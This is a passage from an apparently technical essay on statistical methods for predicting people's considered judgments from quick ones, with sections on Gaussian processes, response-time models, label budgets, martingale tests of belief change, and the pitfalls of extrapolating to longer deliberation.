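Engineers have a similar problem with computer simulations. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combined a few expensive runs of a complex program with many cheap runs of a simpler one, using an oil reservoir as their example. For judgments, their two-level model becomes

slow(x) = s × fast(x) + d(x),

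where x is the question, s is a scale that applies to all questions, and d(x) is a correction that depends on the question. Researchers estimate both from questions that have a fast and a slow label. The correction is a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar questions have similar corrections. Its estimates become less certain for questions unlike any that have slow labels.

If we apply the model to log-odds, it can move an answer of 50%. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so the scale has no effect and the prediction comes entirely from the correction, d(x). If Alice has moved from 50% to about 20% on similar economic questions, d(x) is about −1.4 and the model predicts about 20% for the Keynesian question too. The model needs a measure of how similar two questions are. The inputs for a reservoir are already numbers, but for questions in words, researchers can use a language model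 to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

The model assumes that once we know the fast answer to a question, the fast answers to other questions add no information about its slow answer. *Multifidelity Gaussian process regression for solving nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) states this condition formally. People's answers can easily violate it. If Alice gives 90% to every unflattering claim about a politician she dislikes, we should discount her next 90%, but we can only see the pattern by looking at her other fast answers.

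A single scale can also be too simple. Alice's quick ratings of lectures may be reliable in her own field and nearly worthless in others, in which case the scale should be near 1 for lectures in her field and near 0 for the rest. *Multi-fidelity surrogates for mechanics of composites* (2026) cites this kind of limitation as the reason for nonlinear versions. *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* (2026) describes a version that replaces the scale and the correction with one general function of the question and the fast answer. The extra flexibility probably requires more slow labels.

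The same paper notes that the standard fitting procedure assumes noiseless data, but human ratings are quite noisy. In the Duke University study of research ideas, two ratings of the same idea by the same person had an intraclass correlation of 0.59. Noise of that size in the fast ratings would shrink a true scale of 1 to about 0.59. The smaller scale is right for predicting from a single fast rating, because part of any unusually high rating is chance. If researchers later averaged five independent fast ratings from Alice, most of the noise would cancel and the scale should rise to about 0.88.

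With several time budgets, researchers can chain the models, predicting five-minute answers from 20-second ones and one-hour answers from five-minute ones. Each step has its own scale and correction, and adds its uncertainty to that of the earlier steps. The chain ends at the longest budget because there are no data to fit another step.

### Using the time people take

When people choose between two options, the time they take can indicate how strongly they prefer one. Psychologists usually describe this with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up as a noisy running total until it reaches a boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) writes the total after time τ as

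S(τ) = vτ + B(τ),

where v is the difference in value between options A and B, and B(τ) is random noise. Alice chooses A when the total reaches +½ and B when it reaches −½. The probability that she chooses A is then e^v/(1 + e^v), which is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their reward model. As *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains, that older formula is what remains of the drift-diffusion model if we ignore the time.

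The table shows what the model implies if Alice takes ten seconds on average when she values both options equally.

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| 3 | 95% | 6.0 seconds |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3.9 seconds |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.0 seconds |

It would take hundreds of choices to tell a difference of 5 from a difference of 10, because Alice almost always chooses the better option in both cases. Her average time shows the distinction much sooner, since she takes about half as long when the difference is 10. In the model's own units of time, the difference in value has a simple formula:

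v = (share of choices for A − ½) / average time.

Response times help most when people disagree. Suppose half of the annotators prefer A by 5 points and the other half prefer B by 1 point. A leads by 2 points on average, but only 63% of choices favor it. A reward model fitted as if all annotators had the same preferences would estimate A's lead at about 0.5 points. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* proves that a model given only choices can't always adapt to people with new preferences, and shows that adding response times removes this limitation. Its method assumes that several annotators share each set of preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats faster choices as a sign of stronger preference, and cites evidence that response times improve predictions of new choices.

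The model also makes a prediction about slow judgments. If Alice demands more evidence before answering, this is equivalent to moving both boundaries outward. Moving them out by 60% multiplies the log-odds of her choosing A by exactly 1.6, so a 70% chance becomes 79.5%. This is the same stretching formula, applied to how often she chooses A instead of to a probability she states. It has the same weakness of leaving a 50–50 choice at 50–50.

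It also assumes a constant drift, meaning the evidence Alice finds after an hour points the same way on average as the evidence from the first few seconds. A lecture that looks useful but is full of errors breaks this assumption. She may choose it quickly and confidently, then reject it after checking its sources. Her fast response would then make the wrong prediction more confident.

Long response times are also ambiguous, because people may be reading, struggling with a hard question or doing something else. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), a study of professional chess, found that players' slower decisions were worse on average. More available time was associated with better decisions only when comparing decisions that took equally long. Hard positions take longer and produce more mistakes. A predictor that uses only the time Alice took could therefore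 treat her slowness as a cause of error and predict that giving her more time would harm her judgment. It needs the time allowed as a separate input.

### Asking a language model

A language model can use all of this information at once. In mathematical terms, it estimates

P(slow answer | question, fast answer, budget).

Each training example contains the question, some of Alice's earlier answers, her fast answer, the time she took and the budget the model should predict for. The target is the answer she gave at that budget. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the target. After training, researchers can keep the question and the fast answer fixed and vary only the budget.

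This method assumes much less about how judgments change. The prediction can move away from 50%, and can reverse direction between two minutes and an hour if the training data contain such reversals. A model trained on many reviews of video lectures may also detect the kind of error that Alice would find only by checking sources.

In 2018 this was mostly a hope, because the language models that Evans and colleagues tried overfitted their data. Current models are far better at judging uncertain questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. The gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and to 0.26 in the summer, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals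 still outscored every individual bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reached a similar conclusion on another test. ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how well people would do now.

These tests measure how well bots predict events, but a model of Alice also has to predict her mistakes. Without further training, a strong forecaster might give its own conclusion instead of hers. Training it on her answers, or on those of people like her, should make this less likely.

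The method's main weakness is that researchers can't see its assumptions in a formula. The model might ignore the budget and predict the same answer for 20 seconds and for an hour. It might also ignore the fast answer, in which case Alice's 20 seconds of work add nothing to the prediction. Researchers can test for both by shuffling the budgets or the fast answers among the held-back examples. If the predictions get no worse, the model wasn't using the shuffled input. They should also compare the model with simple stretching, which is hard to beat with only a few hundred slow labels.

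### How many slow labels to buy

All four methods need slow labels, and each slow label uses money that could have bought many fast ones. The trade-off is easiest to calculate when researchers want an average, such as the average rating people would give a chatbot's answers after 30 minutes of thought. They collect fast judgments of n_fast questions and choose n_slow of these at random for slow judgments as well. Their estimate is

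average slow judgment + b × (average fast judgment of all the questions − average fast judgment of the slow-labeled questions).

The second part corrects for an unlucky sample. If the slow-labeled questions happened to receive higher fast ratings than the rest, their slow ratings were probably too high as well, and the formula lowers the estimate. With the best choice of b, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

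(1 − ρ²)/n_slow + ρ²/n_fast,

where ρ is the correlation between fast and slow judgments. Fast judgments account for a share ρ² of the variation in slow ones, and researchers can average that share over all n_fast questions. They can reduce the remaining variation only by buying more slow labels.

For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

n_fast / n_slow = (ρ / √(1 − ρ²)) × √(cost of a slow label / cost of a fast label).

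Suppose a slow judgment takes 30 minutes and a fast one 30 seconds, so that their costs are 60 and 1. The researchers have 6,000 units to spend, or 50 hours of people's time. If they buy only slow labels, they get 100. With a correlation of 0.7, the formula recommends about 7.6 fast labels for every slow one, which comes to about 89 slow labels and 674 fast ones. The variance is then proportional to

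0.51/89 + 0.49/674 ≈ 1/155,

so this mix is as informative as 155 slow labels. By giving up 11 slow labels, the researchers gain as much precision as if they had bought 55 more.

| Correlation | Slow labels | Fast labels | Worth this many slow labels | If fast labels were free and unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 234 | 101 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 416 | 115 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 89 | 674 | 155 | 196 |
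| 0.9 | 79 | 1,263 | 328 | 526 |

The benefit depends heavily on the correlation. Below about 0.25, the researchers would do better to spend everything on slow labels. At a correlation of 0.7, even free fast labels would not quite double the value of the money. In every row, most of the budget goes to slow labels, even though they cost 60 times as much.

If the average slow answer was near 50%, the best trained method's error reductions in the 2018 results, 29% for Fermi questions and 10% for political claims, correspond to correlations of roughly 0.54 and 0.32 between predicted and actual slow judgments. At the same prices, such predictions would make the budget worth about 120 slow labels for the Fermi questions and 102 for the political claims. Improving the predictor helps more than making fast labels cheaper. If a language model could raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9, the same 50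 hours of human time would be worth nearly three times as much.

### Correcting a biased predictor

A model's prediction can replace the quick human judgment in the formula, an approach statisticians call prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is the average prediction over all questions plus the average difference between slow judgments and predictions on the questions that have both.

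Suppose a model predicts an average approval rate of 62% for 10,000 chatbot answers. Researchers pick 400 of these at random and ask people for 30-minute judgments. The model's average prediction for the 400 is 60%, but people approve 52% of them. The predictions are 8 points too high, so the researchers subtract 8 from 62 and get a corrected estimate of 54% for all 10,000. If the predictions were 20 points too high everywhere, the correction would be 20 points and the estimate would still be right on average.

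The correction works only if the slow-labeled questions are a random sample, or if researchers know each question's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly. They must also keep these labels out of the model's training data. A model that had memorized the 400 judgments would appear unbiased on them, so the correction would be zero. The method corrects only the average and doesn't identify which of the 10,000 predictions are wrong, which matters if a developer wants to train an AI on individual predictions.

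In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to survey sampling and apply it to training. Developers increasingly use AI judges instead of people to compare answers, but these judges tend to favor long answers and whichever answer comes first. Adding some human labels doesn't remove this bias. If an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 65% of 10,000 comparisons, and people prefer it in 50% of 500 similar ones, the longer answer still wins 64% of the combined comparisons.

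Xia and colleagues instead have the AI judge label the human-labeled comparisons too. They calculate the model's training loss on those comparisons once with the AI's labels and once with the human ones. The difference estimates how much the AI's bias distorts the loss, and they subtract it from the loss on the large AI-labeled dataset. If the human-labeled answers came from a different chatbot, they also reweight those answers to resemble the ones in the large dataset. In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the corrected models came close to models trained entirely on clean labels, although in some tests the "human" labels came from another model. The same correction could use fast judgments in place of the AI's labels and slow judgments in place of the human ones.

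### Choosing which questions get slow labels

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study a spending problem with three kinds of data: free guesses from two AI models, cheap comparisons in which a person says which guess is closer to the truth, and expensive true labels. They show that it pays to buy some comparisons if

price of a true label / price of a comparison > extra information in a true label / extra information in a comparison,

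where "extra" means beyond what the free guesses already provide. If a true label is five times as informative as a comparison but costs 60 times as much, the best plan includes comparisons. Dong and colleagues also prove that comparisons can't replace true labels altogether. As the share of true labels approaches zero, the variance grows without limit. The first term of the earlier formula, (1 − ρ²)/n_slow, behaves in the same way unless fast judgments predict slow ones perfectly.

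Their method also decides which items should get true labels, concentrating on those where a label would reduce the variance most. They tested it on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, to measure how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". The method gave narrower 90% confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, and the intervals still contained the right value about 90% of the time. It also did better than a version that chose items at random. But the researchers derived the cheap comparisons from the human ratings, so the comparisons never contradicted the ratings. Alice's fast judgments will often contradict her slow ones, so the gains could be smaller.

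When some questions are more likely to be selected than others, each slow label has to be weighted by one divided by its question's chance of selection, so a question with a 10% chance counts as ten. Every question therefore needs some chance of being selected. If all the slow judgments went to questions where people's fast answers were near 50%, nobody would discover which of the confident fast answers were wrong.

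*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulates a tournament of pairwise comparisons that favors pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. The tournament needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons to rank 100 items, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to produce a better ranking. The simulated judges had fixed preferences plus random noise. Real judges may also share systematic errors, which no choice of pairs would remove.

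Researchers must also divide the budget among people. An AI may predict Alice well and Bob badly, and a plan that minimizes the average error can leave Bob poorly represented. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates where an AI's predictions of people's preferences are likely to be wrong by checking them against three other models. It then buys labels where the expected benefit is greatest, giving extra weight to a chosen group and to people whom the AI predicts badly. Using purchased labels for 20% of comparisons and AI predictions for the rest closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on correct labels alone. The people in these training experiments were simulated, so the figures don't show how well the method would work for real people.

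Every guarantee here applies only to time budgets at which researchers have collected slow labels. In the example of the 10,000 chatbot answers, 54% is the estimated share that people would approve after 30 minutes. If they would approve only 40% after a month, the estimate is 14 points too high for month-long judgment. Buying more 30-minute labels would only narrow the margin of error around 54%. Researchers can give a language model a budget of one month and get a number back, but they have no month-long labels to correct its bias.

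## Which changes of mind can be predicted

A language model will return a prediction for any question and budget, even when there is no trend to find. In the earlier coin example, Alice's answer of 2/3 was going to rise or fall after the next flip, but the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, averaged to zero. The same is true of every belief held by a coherent reasoner, someone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability.

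### Why a coherent belief has no trend

Suppose Alice plans to check Romney's claim tomorrow by looking up the Massachusetts budget. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the figures will favor him, which would make her 70% confident in the claim. Otherwise her confidence will be 10%. She should then be 40% confident today, because 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. In general, if A is the claim and s is the favorable finding,

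P(A) = P(s) × P(A | s) + P(not s) × P(A | not s).

The left side is Alice's belief today. The right side is the average of the beliefs she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. So her expected belief tomorrow equals her belief today. The same holds for any number of possible findings, and repeating the calculation day by day extends the result to a month or a year. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

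Only the average change in confidence has to be zero. If Alice is 90% sure of a claim and her research will settle it, her confidence will probably rise by 10 points, with a smaller chance that it falls by 90.

The probabilities in the formula are also Alice's own. Somebody else can rely on the result only if her probabilities match how often things actually happen and her later beliefs still take account of what she knows now. Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and she receives two independent hints about it, each right 75% of the time. If the first hint favors the claim, she correctly says 75%. If she then forgets that hint and relies only on the second, her new answer will also be calibrated. But the second hint will agree with the first only 62.5% of the time, so her answer will fall from 75% to about 56% on average.

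### What a predictor can still gain

Suppose Alice answers 60% to each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions after 20 seconds, and a week of research then leads her to a firm yes or no. If her fast answers are calibrated against her own verdicts, she will end at yes on 600 of them. A predictor that knows only her fast answer has to give the same prediction q every time. Its expected squared error is

0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)².

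The best choice is to repeat her 60%, which gives an error of 0.24. Predicting 70%, on the assumption that she will grow more confident, would give an error of 0.25.

Now suppose another predictor can sort the questions into two equal groups. Alice will end at yes on 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, which still averages 60%. By predicting 90% for one group and 30% for the other, it gets an error of

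½ × (0.9 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.15.

The whole gain of 0.09 comes from information about the questions that was missing from Alice's fast answers. For example, the first group might consist of claims from a source whose figures are usually accurate. Her answers show no general trend, so none of the gain comes from one.

### Where trends come from

Real people are not perfectly coherent, so their answers can change in predictable directions. One cause is noise. If Alice's fast ratings average 5 out of 10 and she gives an idea an 8, part of the difference is probably chance. With an intraclass correlation of 0.59, as in the Duke University study, the best prediction of her next rating is about 6.8, even if she does no further thinking.

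Misplaced confidence is another cause, and stretching or shrinking Alice's log-odds can correct it. The right adjustment may depend on how strong her evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. A predictor should therefore expect Alice to become less confident in a quick opinion based on a single anecdote, while she will probably become more confident in one based on a large, careful study.

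People may also fail to account for arguments and events they could have expected. Carlsmith, a philosopher, describes people who became much more worried about the dangers of AI after trying a new system such as GPT-4. This makes sense if the system was better than they had expected. But suppose Bob is 90% sure that next year's system will be impressive. He knows that he would put the risk of disaster at 30% if it is, and at 10% if it isn't. His estimate today should therefore be 28%. If he says 10%, we can predict that his estimate will rise by 18 points on average.

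This last cause is probably the most useful for predicting considered judgments. The main arguments on many disputed questions have already been published, and a language model may have learned them in training, whereas Alice won't encounter them in her first 20 seconds. If the model has also learned which arguments people like her usually find convincing, it can predict what she will conclude.

### Testing people's changes of mind

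Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test for trends without knowing what evidence people saw or what they should have concluded from it. They compare two quantities. If a belief changes from p to p′, its movement is (p′ − p)². Its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a coherent reasoner, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, since both come to

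E[(p′)²] − p²

when the average of p′ is p. In the example with 1,000 questions, learning which group a question belongs to moves the belief from 60% to 90% or 30%. The squared movement is 0.09 either way, and the average uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.24 to 0.15.

A coherent person can't keep changing their mind by large amounts without becoming more certain. Someone who starts at 50% and eventually reaches certainty should accumulate 0.25 of movement on average, where movement is the sum of squared changes in probability. Each swing between 40% and 60% adds 0.04, so about six swings reach that average. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a total above 2.07, or about 52 swings, would occur less than 5% of the time. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a language model's sequence of answers because the property guarantees that the model's beliefs approach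 a limit.

The largest test of individuals used data from a 2011 to 2014 forecasting study in which 3,408 volunteers gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events and could revise them at any time. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. Random error could produce such an excess, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the error would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%, which they consider implausible. People also differed consistently in how much excess movement they showed. Among forecasters who gave an above-average number of probabilities, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

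For a single change, the excess works out to

(2p − 1)(p − p′),

which is positive when the belief moves back toward 50%. On average, the forecasters did move back that way. The mean excess was 0.0137 per change. If every change had started from 80%, this would mean an average fall of about 2.3 points each time. A predictor could use this trend, although it is small compared with the effect of actual news.

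Biases differ in how they affect the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who receive 20 hints, each 75% accurate, and then learn the truth. A coherent person would have a ratio of 1.

| Bias | Error in the simulation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | Gives the earlier belief 75% of its proper weight | 2.44 |
| Confirmation bias | Gives the earlier belief 125% of its proper weight | 0.90 |
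| Overreaction | Gives new evidence 125% of its proper weight | 1.27 |
| Underreaction | Gives new evidence 75% of its proper weight | 0.73 |

The forecasters' ratio of 1.20 is compatible with overreaction or mild base-rate neglect, and the ratio alone can't distinguish them.

Markets pool many people's opinions and show less of a trend. On the betting exchange Betfair, the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty was 1.05 across 286,257 sporting events, and 1.01 without the smallest trades. The excess is much larger in people's expectations about their own pay. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a US national survey and found a ratio of 5.18. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this. People also changed their expectations more after wage offers higher than they had expected.

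The test has two limitations for research on time budgets. First, it cannot detect errors in a change that starts at 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. In the pilot by Evans and colleagues, 50% was the most common answer in the first five seconds of a Fermi question. Second, most of these data record how people responded to news over weeks or months, not how they changed their minds by thinking longer about the same facts.

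### Testing language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied language models as they reasoned through a question step by step. They estimated the model's belief before and after each step and fitted the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. For a coherent reasoner it should be zero, apart from chance. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, the expected change at every step is 5 percentage points higher for a belief of 80% than for a belief of 30%.

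They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three system prompts. The questions came from forecasting sites, from ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their opinions) and from decisions about whether to accept papers at a machine learning conference. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question source had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Asking the models to think critically made little difference, with an average across all tests of 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with none. Having a model debate a copy of itself reduced entrenchment.

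Entrenchment was also associated with worse forecasts. When the models reasoned alone, an entrenchment score of zero corresponded to a squared error slightly below 0.25, the error from always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to an error above 0.25. He and colleagues did not establish this link for the conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

The scores depend on how the researchers measured belief. They gave the reasoning to a second model, usually GPT-4o, and asked it, as an independent observer, for its own probability after each step. This partly measures how persuasive the reasoning is to a reader. Two people who rated about 20 problems each mostly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they had read the same reasoning. The tested models are also well behind current ones, and the study did not systematically cover reasoning trained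 by reinforcement learning.

Researchers could calculate the same score for people's fast and slow answers, but noise would affect it. If two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.59 and have the same spread, regressing the change on the first rating gives a slope of −0.41, even if nobody has thought any further. A negative slope therefore doesn't prove that people overreacted. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to AI agents and warns that the tests can misclassify a rational agent as overreacting. Repeated ratings at the same budget would show how much of the slope comes from noise.

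### When a model of a judge beats the judge

Noise is also the easiest of these problems to correct. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic, using only each patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, that came as close as possible to that person's ratings. The patients' diagnoses were already known, but he didn't use them to fit the formulas.

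The formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of comparisons. The typical correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Even when Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formula was more accurate in 72% of comparisons. Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping.

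The formula works because it applies people's rules consistently, whereas people themselves vary, for instance when they are tired or bored. In Goldberg's data, the part of a typical psychologist's ratings that a linear formula could reproduce contributed about 0.24 to the correlation, and subtler patterns contributed about 0.05. The formula lost the subtler patterns, but applying the same weights every time raised the first part's contribution to 0.31.

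Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removed even more noise and gave a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to these averages reached only 0.33, so modeling no longer helped. The best possible weights for the same 11 scores, chosen using the diagnoses, would have given 0.46. Much of the remaining gap comes from weights that the psychologists got wrong as a group, which neither averaging nor imitating their judgments can correct.

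The formula may not need the judge's expertise. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Robyn Dawes reported that linear formulas with random weights also beat human judges, as long as each piece of information counted in the right direction. A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), confirmed that models of judges do better than the judges. The advantage was greater when the standard for a right answer was objective than when it was subjective, as it often is for the judgments developers want to predict.

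A model of Alice's 20-second ratings could therefore predict her slow judgments better than a single fast rating does, because it estimates what she would say after 20 seconds on an average day. But when a lecture looks useful and is full of errors, she will approve of it after 20 seconds on nearly every day, and the model will predict approval. To predict that she will reject it after an hour, the model needs examples of her slow judgments or must be able to identify the errors itself.

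### Thinking without new evidence

The martingale argument assumes that Alice changes her mind because she learns something about the world. But given more time, she may only think harder about what she already knows. A perfectly coherent reasoner would gain nothing from thinking harder. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that the laws of probability require us to be at least as sure of every mathematical truth as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. No human can meet this standard. Alice may know how much a quarter weighs and how large Canada is and still be unsure of the answer to the Fermi question for several minutes.

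Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard that a limited reasoner can meet. They treat probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 40% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 40 cents. The reasoner revises its prices every day as a slow process proves more theorems. It counts as a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast algorithm can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited loss. If the prices for some recognizable class of statements reliably rose, a trader could profit by buying early and selling later, so the reasoner must learn to raise them sooner.

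From this standard they prove a version of the martingale rule, which they call "no expected net update". For a sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂ and so on that a fast algorithm can list,

today's probability of φₙ ≈ today's expectation of the later probability of φₙ,

where the difference approaches zero as the day n increases. The rule can therefore hold approximately even for changes that come from thinking alone. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a particular question on a particular day, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Nothing suggests that people come close to its standard either.

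The theory is still useful because it shows how the limit depends on the predictor's computing power. A reasoner who can't calculate the 87,653rd digit of π should give a 10% probability to its being a 7. Over many such digits, a similarly limited observer could find no usable trend in these answers. But a computer that has calculated the digits can predict every change in the reasoner's beliefs. Similarly, a language model that works out a Fermi question in advance may be able to predict which way Alice will change her answer before she starts calculating.

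A belief with no predictable trend may still not become more accurate. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a reasoner who is 50% sure of a statement and expects to become certain of the wrong answer, whichever that is. The expected future belief is still 50%, so the martingale rule holds, but the reasoner has no reason to trust that future belief. Logical inductors satisfy a further condition that rules this out. Roughly, if they learn that they will later give a statement a probability above p, they give it at least about p now. For people, we need separate evidence that their slow judgments are better than their fast ones.

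### Changes of values

The rule also requires A to be the same statement today and tomorrow, and to be either true or false. How much Bob cares about his career compared with his family is not a probability, so he can coherently expect to care less about his career once he has children without caring less about it now.

If Bob instead asks which priorities he would endorse after a year's reflection, he is asking about a fact, so the rule applies to his probabilities for each answer. His current priorities still don't have to match the ones he expects to endorse, because reflection may change what he values. A predictable change of this kind doesn't mean he has overlooked something.

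This makes some of the results for language models harder to interpret. When the models reasoned alone, the highest average Martingale Score came from ChangeMyView, where many of the questions are about values. He and colleagues treat predictable changes there as failures of reasoning, as they do in forecasting. That is reasonable if a model's answer is a probability that a statement is true, but if the answer expresses how strongly the model favors a moral position, the same slope doesn't by itself show a mistake.

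## Carrying a trend past the longest observed budget

When people's judgments follow a trend, researchers can fit a curve to the judgments made at observed budgets and extend it to longer ones. The extension can be unreliable even when the curve fits well, because curves that match at every observed budget can diverge widely beyond the longest one.

### Three curves for the same data

Suppose researchers want to know whether people approve of a chatbot's advice. They give 400 people one minute each to decide, and they give three other groups of 400 people 4, 16 and 64 minutes. Approval is 50% after one minute, then 61%, 69% and 73%. With 400 judgments, the standard error of a percentage near 50% is

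√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 2.5 points,

and it is slightly smaller for the higher percentages. Here are three formulas for the share who approve after t minutes:

- Curve A: 0.80 − 0.30 × t^−0.35
- Curve B: 1 − 0.49 × t^−0.143
- Curve C: 0.50 + 0.115k − 0.0375 × k(k − 1)/2, where k = log₄ t

In curve C, k is the number of times the budget has quadrupled, so it is 0 at one minute and 3 at 64 minutes.

| Budget | Observed | Curve A | Curve B | Curve C |
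|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 minutes | 61% | 61.5% | 59.8% | 61.5% |
| 16 minutes | 69% | 68.6% | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| 64 minutes | 73% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| 4.3 hours | – | 75.7% | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| 17 hours | – | 77.3% | 81.8% | 70.0% |
| 2.8 days | – | 78.4% | 85.1% | 62.8% |
| 11 days | – | 79.0% | 87.8% | 51.8% |
| 45 days | – | 79.4% | 90.0% | 37.0% |
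| Unlimited | – | 80% | 100% | no limit |

All three curves stay within one standard error of every observation. After 45 days, they put approval at 79%, 90% and 37%. (These are days of uninterrupted thought. At eight hours a day, 45 of them would take more than half a year of working days.)

Each curve could describe a plausible course of events. In curve A, people settle the easy points early, and a fifth of them are never persuaded. In curve B, people eventually drop every objection. Curve C resembles the lecture that looks useful but is full of errors, because early thought clears up misunderstandings that counted against the advice and later checking uncovers its flaws. Approval peaks at about 74% after 2 hours and 20 minutes, so all four observations come from before the peak. Curve C falls below 0% after about 19 months, so it can't continue forever and can't provide an idealized verdict,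 even if it is accurate for the first few weeks.

Simpler curves have the same problem. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that AI models' scores commonly rise with spending either as a power law or as a straight line against the logarithm of spending. A straight line against the logarithm of time, 51.7% plus 7.7 points for each quadrupling, also fits the four approval figures within one standard error, but it passes 100% after about four days.

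### Why a small error changes the limit so much

Curves A and B come from the same formula, L − a × t^−b, where L is the ceiling. Under this formula, each time the budget quadruples, approval gains a fixed fraction r of what it gained the previous time. The gains after the top budget add up to

last gain × r / (1 − r).

For curve A, the last gain is 4.4 points and r is 0.62, which leaves 7 points to come. For curve B, the last gain is 5.9 points and r is 0.82, which leaves 27. The remaining gain is so sensitive to r because its formula divides by 1 − r, which gets small as r approaches 1.

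The data give only a rough estimate of r. The observed gains were 11, 8 and 4 points, but each is a difference between two uncertain percentages and has a standard error of more than 3 points. The last two gains could easily have been 6 and 6, which would show no sign of a ceiling. The data are also compatible with a much lower ceiling than curve A's. The curve 0.75 − 0.25 × t^−0.5, which has a ceiling of 75%, gives 50%, 62.5%, 68.8% and 71.9% and fits better than curve B. With this formula, the data are compatible with any ceiling from 75% to 100%.

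Larger samples would help somewhat. If curve A were correct, the researchers would need more than 2,000 judgments at each budget before they could expect to rule out a ceiling of 100% at the usual 5% level, and even then only for curves of this form. Curves A and C never differ by more than 0.6 points at the four observed budgets, so no realistic sample would distinguish them there.

In statistics, data identify a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible value for it. If we know that the formula L − a × t^−b is right, exact approval rates at four budgets identify the ceiling, L. Without that knowledge, they identify nothing beyond 64 minutes, because a smooth curve through the four points can continue in any direction. The margin of error for a fitted ceiling doesn't include this uncertainty about the formula, because statistical software calculates it from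 the noise in the judgments, assuming the formula is right.

### What would narrow the choice

The most direct remedy is to collect judgments at longer budgets. At 4.3 hours, adjacent curves still differ by only about 2 points, too little for 400 judgments to distinguish. At 17 hours, the three curves give 77%, 82% and 70%. With 400 judgments, the standard error would be about 2 points, small enough to tell curve C from the others and probably A from B. But the 17-hour judgments would take 6,800 hours of people's time, whereas all the original data took 567. Adding budgets of 2, 8 and 32 minutes would take less time, but it would mostly add data where the curves agree.

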